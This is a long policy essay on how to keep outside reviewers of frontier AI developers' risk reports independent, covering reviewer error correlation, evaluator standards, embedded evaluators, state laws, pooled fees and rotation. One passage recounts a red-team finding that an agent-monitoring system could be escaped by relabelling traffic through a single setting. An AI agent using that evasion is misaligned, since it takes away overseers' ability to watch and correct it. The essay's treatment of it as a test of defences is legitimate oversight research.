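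Nobody knows *r*, the correlation between reviewers' errors, for AI threat models. Measuring it requires comparing reviewers' answers with the truth, which is rarely available for catastrophes that haven't happened. Researchers can't infer it from agreement alone, since reviewers who agree may all be right. They could measure it on laboratory questions with known answers, but experts might share more errors when guessing what terrorists will do than when explaining why an experiment failed.

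Only one reviewer has to notice a route to harm that a threat model has missed, so averaging reviewers' judgments is also the wrong way to find one. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If they all think alike, so that either everyone notices or nobody does, the probability stays at 40%.

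A lone dissenter is especially valuable when few experts are qualified. Ackerman and colleagues took the median of several experts' ratings for each answer and discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it. If four experts rated an answer's danger 2 out of 10 and a fifth rated it 9, the rule would discard the 9. The rule moved the medians by less than 2%, and it's a reasonable way to remove typing errors, but the fifth expert might have been the only one who recognised the danger. Applied to the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1, the same rule would have removed one chemist's score of 0 and left two identical scores.

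## Rules meant to protect a reviewer's independence

Reviewers wrote many of the rules meant to keep them independent. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, published one set as the AEF-1 standard (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). SecureBio helped write it, follows it in every model assessment and has added some rules of its own.

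### AEF-1 and SecureBio's additions

The table lists the standard's main requirements, how SecureBio meets each one, and what a developer could still do to a reviewer that meets them all.

| Requirement | SecureBio's practice | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough access and resources | Asks for versions without filters or trained refusals, and reports which versions it got | Say no, or allow only a few days |
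| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses any funding, and takes no money that depends on results | Hire someone else next time |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public report | Ask only about the model's abilities, never about the risk argument |
| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, settings and dates of access | Keep its own evidence private |
| Protection of sensitive information | Removes hazardous details and trade secrets, and states whether this affects the conclusions | Call an embarrassing fact a trade secret |

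The rules deal best with payment, since they forbid the worst kind of fee and let readers see whether there was a fee. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, also praise the standard's rule that people should not evaluate a developer if they or their immediate family own a direct stake in it. This removes one conflict that comes with a small pool of experts, but an expert who owns no shares and hopes to work for the developer next year can still take part.

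A standard for reviewers does little about their hope of further work, because it can't oblige a developer to hire a critic again. It also can't oblige a developer to give reviewers enough time, as SecureBio found when it had four days with GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer given too little time can refuse the job, which may leave the model with no outside test, or do what it can and tell readers that its access was insufficient. SecureBio promises to tell readers when its access is insufficient.

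SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody can take its findings out of context. Readers could learn from its report that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 66% of high-risk prompts. Developers see the report beforehand but can't remove a bad result. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to print, using its BioTIER list of requests that models should refuse, or advice from academics, civil society and governments. A biosecurity firm needs this discretion, but a nervous one could also use it to leave out a criticism, and readers would have to trust the firm that the missing passage didn't matter.

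Some of SecureBio's other rules protect its tests. It keeps a separate set of tasks private. If a model scored 80% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, it had probably seen the shared ones during training. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to help it find leaked copies, forbids developers to train on the tests, and reports only overall scores so that nobody can tune a model to particular tasks. These precautions guard against developers gaming their scores, but they do little about a reviewer's biases or oversights. If SecureBio's experts overlooked a route to a weapon when they wrote the shared tasks, they probably overlooked it in the private ones too.

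SecureBio names no outside body that checks whether it follows these rules. Readers can check some of them, such as whether a report discloses funding and lists the tests, but they can't tell whether SecureBio softened a sentence after a client called or decided that a report wasn't worth publishing. The rules are still useful, because if a client asks a scientist to drop a finding, the scientist can point to SecureBio's public promise not to do so.

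### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer free to choose when it is reviewed may commission reviews mainly when it expects to like the findings. The Trust's power addresses this problem, which a reviewer's own rules can't solve.

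As thezvi noted, the Trust did not use its power to require a review of the August 2026 report. A reviewer gains little from a power that the Trust keeps for emergencies. If the Trust required a review of every chapter of every report, Anthropic couldn't respond to a harsh review by skipping the next one, and the Trust could ask for a review without signaling distrust.

The Trust could also hear reviewers' complaints. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to raise serious, unresolved concerns with an oversight body, and suggest the Trust for Anthropic and the Safety and Security Committee for OpenAI. A contractor that found a flaw in a biological threat model would then not have to rely entirely on the managers who wrote the model to address it.

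### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar promise.

METR had already tried this at Anthropic in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The system monitored only traffic that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from its programming tool, Claude Code. An agent could escape monitoring by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

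A wrongly applied flag had also kept Anthropic's biological filters off contractor traffic for eleven months, and an embedded reviewer might have had a fair chance of finding that gap. However, Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with alignment and the monitoring and control of internal AI agents. A biosecurity or cybersecurity firm would need a wider brief to examine how Anthropic or OpenAI reasons about misuse by outsiders.

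Embedding a reviewer with the client does little to ease the reviewer's worry about the next contract, and months of sharing an office could make that worry worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the reviewer's coworkers who don't work on site should periodically review the findings.

The developers also still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic picked Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and OpenAI picked its four assessors. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams too. OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo may interview, which limits Apollo's ability to compare the official account with what other staff say, one of the main benefits of being on site.

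No fee for any of these arrangements appears to be public. The AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for embedded work. Drawing on these, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on commercial ties because it also promotes Anthropic's tools.

Editorial control has been harder to settle. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with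 some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

A contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts the evaluator depends on what counts as confidential. The details of how a filter works, for instance, may be a trade secret and also the best evidence that the filter fails. More than 200 researchers have asked in an open letter for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for reviewers against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

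### What the law requires

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to carry out an independent audit. This should make reviewers more willing to criticize a developer, because it can't respond by dropping the audit. But the developer hires the auditor, so it can still look for a more agreeable one.

The Illinois audit also has a narrow scope. It checks whether the developer has complied with the relevant section of the law, which requires, among other things, publishing a framework that explains how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could probably confirm that the framework was published without checking whether the developer's biological threat model left out an important attacker.

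California passed two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A public register could show how many firms do this work, but registration doesn't change who pays them. Under SB 813, organisations that want to call themselves independent verifiers must get the state's approval by 2028, which requires them to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use an approved verifier, and if verifiers differ in how strict they are, a developer can choose the most lenient and still advertise the state's approval. Connecticut has gone further on selection, since the state itself will choose up to five organisations for a pilot scheme.

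Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. In biology, the requirements for qualification and independence can conflict, because the best-qualified people have often helped to build the developer's tests. As in Illinois, the developer arranges the work. Because the provision concerns tests of models, a signatory could satisfy it without asking anyone to judge its risk argument.

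In a June policy framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) argued that the law should require that judgement. Large developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the latest risk report. The evaluator would have to say whether the reasoning was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether they disagreed with the rating for each kind of risk. Cyber attacks are one of the four kinds, so Anthropic would have to write the cyber argument that its 2026 risk reports lack, which a security firm could then dispute.

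The framework also says that evaluators should generally be free to publish what they like, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. By October, Anthropic was reserving the right to approve reports from evaluators it hadn't worked with before. The difference shows why a reviewer would prefer a law to a promise, though a company can reasonably want to keep that right until a law requires its competitors to give it up too.

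### Pooled fees and assigned reviewers

Several proposals would stop developers from paying their own reviewers. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests a common AI Assessment Fund, initially funded by the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies could set this up without waiting for legislation, but they could also stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues point to a similar weakness in the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

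Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make payment compulsory and divide the work among separate bodies:

- An oversight body decides which reviewers are qualified and inspects their work.
- A fund administrator collects fees from developers on a sliding scale, then assigns and pays the reviewers.
- Reviewers bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator compares prices only among plans that are good enough.
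- Where several reviewers qualify, rotation or competition decides who gets the job.
- A developer can object to a reviewer who has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't choose one.

The administrator would pay reviewers as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would never see the findings. Reviewers would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Ruling out a bonus for each failure is unusual and sensible, because such a bonus would reward exaggeration. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating assessments, and neither the developers nor the original reviewer could block its use.

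Anthropic's framework instead aims to prevent what it calls "evaluator shopping" by having a government agency rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agency could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes were high.

Random assignment does more than pooled fees to protect a candid reviewer. If a lottery decides who reviews the next model, a harsh verdict doesn't reduce a firm's chance of getting the job, which removes the main penalty for candour in the earlier example of a softened review. A firm that also licenses tests or sells anything else to the developer could still lose that income. Under competitive bidding, the firm would still want to please its client, but that would be the administrator, which has no AI model to sell. The administrator might have political preferences, and Kalkar and colleagues admit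 that ideological conflicts are harder to detect and contain than financial ones.

The Gujarat experiment combined assigned auditors and central payment with repeat measurements. The nearest equivalent to those measurements here is inspection by the oversight body, which would examine some reviews at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. A reviewer whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Inspectors could tell whether a reviewer had noticed that a survey's answer options were too coarse to support a claim, even though they couldn't tell whether a biological threat model was true.

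Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only within a boundary agreed beforehand, and payment to depend partly on following the approved plan. This is a drawback for reviews of threat models, because a threat model's worst flaw is often something its writers left out, which may lie outside the boundary. Reviewers could change the plan if they documented and justified the change, and would have to list what they had excluded. A good plan for a biological or cyber review would probably need to set aside time for looking beyond the developer's list of attackers.

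### Fixed terms and cooling-off periods

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, or wait for a period before taking a job with a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. Nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing have similar rules. Rotation limits how familiar evaluators become with a developer, and a waiting period reduces the influence of a possible future job on their reviews. But it also makes the work less attractive to people who already have few employers to choose from.

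Charnock and colleagues also want reviewers to have a continuous presence inside each developer and to publish a report at least every quarter. Rotation conflicts with this because each new team has to learn the developer's systems again, and METR's finding about Claude Code depended on knowing them well. Changing the individuals while keeping the firm would preserve some of that knowledge, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

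A fixed, non-renewable term would remove a firm's incentive to please a developer in the hope of being rehired. A firm hired to review one developer for exactly three years would have no renewal to lose, and it would have no reason to fear dismissal halfway through if the contract ruled out early termination over an unwelcome finding. Meta's Oversight Board has a version of this protection, since a separate group of trustees, who also serve fixed terms, must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract.

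### Reviewing one's own tests

American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. By the same logic, Kalkar and colleagues would bar AI reviewers from selling advice or fixes to the developers they evaluate. If applied strictly, this rule would force SecureBio to choose between helping developers design safeguards and assessing their models, and it would bar Deloitte from reviewing the Anthropic threat model it advised on.

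Such a ban is the only rule discussed here that deals directly with self-review. It also has a serious drawback in biology, where the people who built a test know its weaknesses best. A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. The firm that wrote a test could run and explain it, while someone else judged whether the results supported the developer's conclusion. SecureBio could then review an argument about novel weapons that relied on other people's tests, despite its own work on known weapons.

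### Publishing disagreement

METR's review of the February risk report is an example of published dissent. METR published both versions, explained the differences in an appendix, and promised an update if Anthropic's final text changed in a way that affected METR's opinions. Readers could see which objections Anthropic had answered with a correction and which remained.

Other proposals would make this normal. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any redaction was material to the report's conclusions. The developer would then publish a reply stating which recommendations it intended to adopt. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* adds a separate reviewer with security expertise, who would decide what was too dangerous to publish. The public version would still include the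 evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement.

A referee would be especially useful in biology, where a developer can plausibly call almost any detail hazardous. At present, the reviewer and the developer decide between themselves which details are hazardous, and both may prefer a shorter report. The referee would also need to know a lot about biological weapons, so the proposal would occupy one more of the few experts in the field.

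Reviewers also need some protection from lawsuits if they are to disagree in public. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Anthropic's framework would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who report safety concerns to the authorities in good faith.

### Cost, delay and leaks

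Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If a thorough annual review cost $5 million, a hypothetical figure, that would be 1% of the revenue threshold. Cost is a bigger concern for small developers, which is why Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale.

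Delay is harder to dismiss. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days, about half of that time, and inviting bids, comparing plans and signing a contract would add more. Anthropic had already moved on to a stronger model when METR's review of the February report came out. A fund that opened bidding for each release would keep publishing verdicts on models that developers had already replaced. Assigning a reviewer to a developer for a fixed term, before the next model exists, would avoid most of the delay.

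Adding reviewers also gives more people access to unfiltered models and dangerous biological details. An experienced contractor can make a serious mistake with a model it is testing, as Irregular did with its open internet connection. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to match their security to the sensitivity of their access, which a small nonprofit might struggle to afford.

Having reviewers work on the developer's premises and laptops reduces the risk of leaks but gives the developer more control. Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed having their employees observe embedded evaluators. Staff might be less willing to mention a problem to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

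### Too few firms to rotate among

These rules could leave no qualified reviewer available if governments adopted them all together. Suppose four firms can judge a developer's biological argument. Two of them helped build the developer's tests, so a ban on self-review excludes them. A third is ineligible because it has just finished its fixed term. That leaves one firm for the random draw, and it may be busy or advising the regulator.

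Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and on new entrants, and would let several specialists form a team with one organisation accountable for the result. They note that nobody has yet created the criteria or institutions needed to certify AI evaluators. Anthropic's framework suggests that a public agency could eventually supplement or replace the private reviewers. Both plans would take years, and the agency would recruit from the same small group of experts.

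Until there are more reviewers, it makes sense to start with the rules that need the fewest extra people. A developer can let its existing reviewer publish disagreements and promise not to end the contract over them. Neither this nor pooled fees would require more reviewers. Rotation and a strict ban on self-review would, and governments that impose them too early might replace a knowledgeable reviewer who has a conflict of interest with an independent one who doesn't understand the biology.
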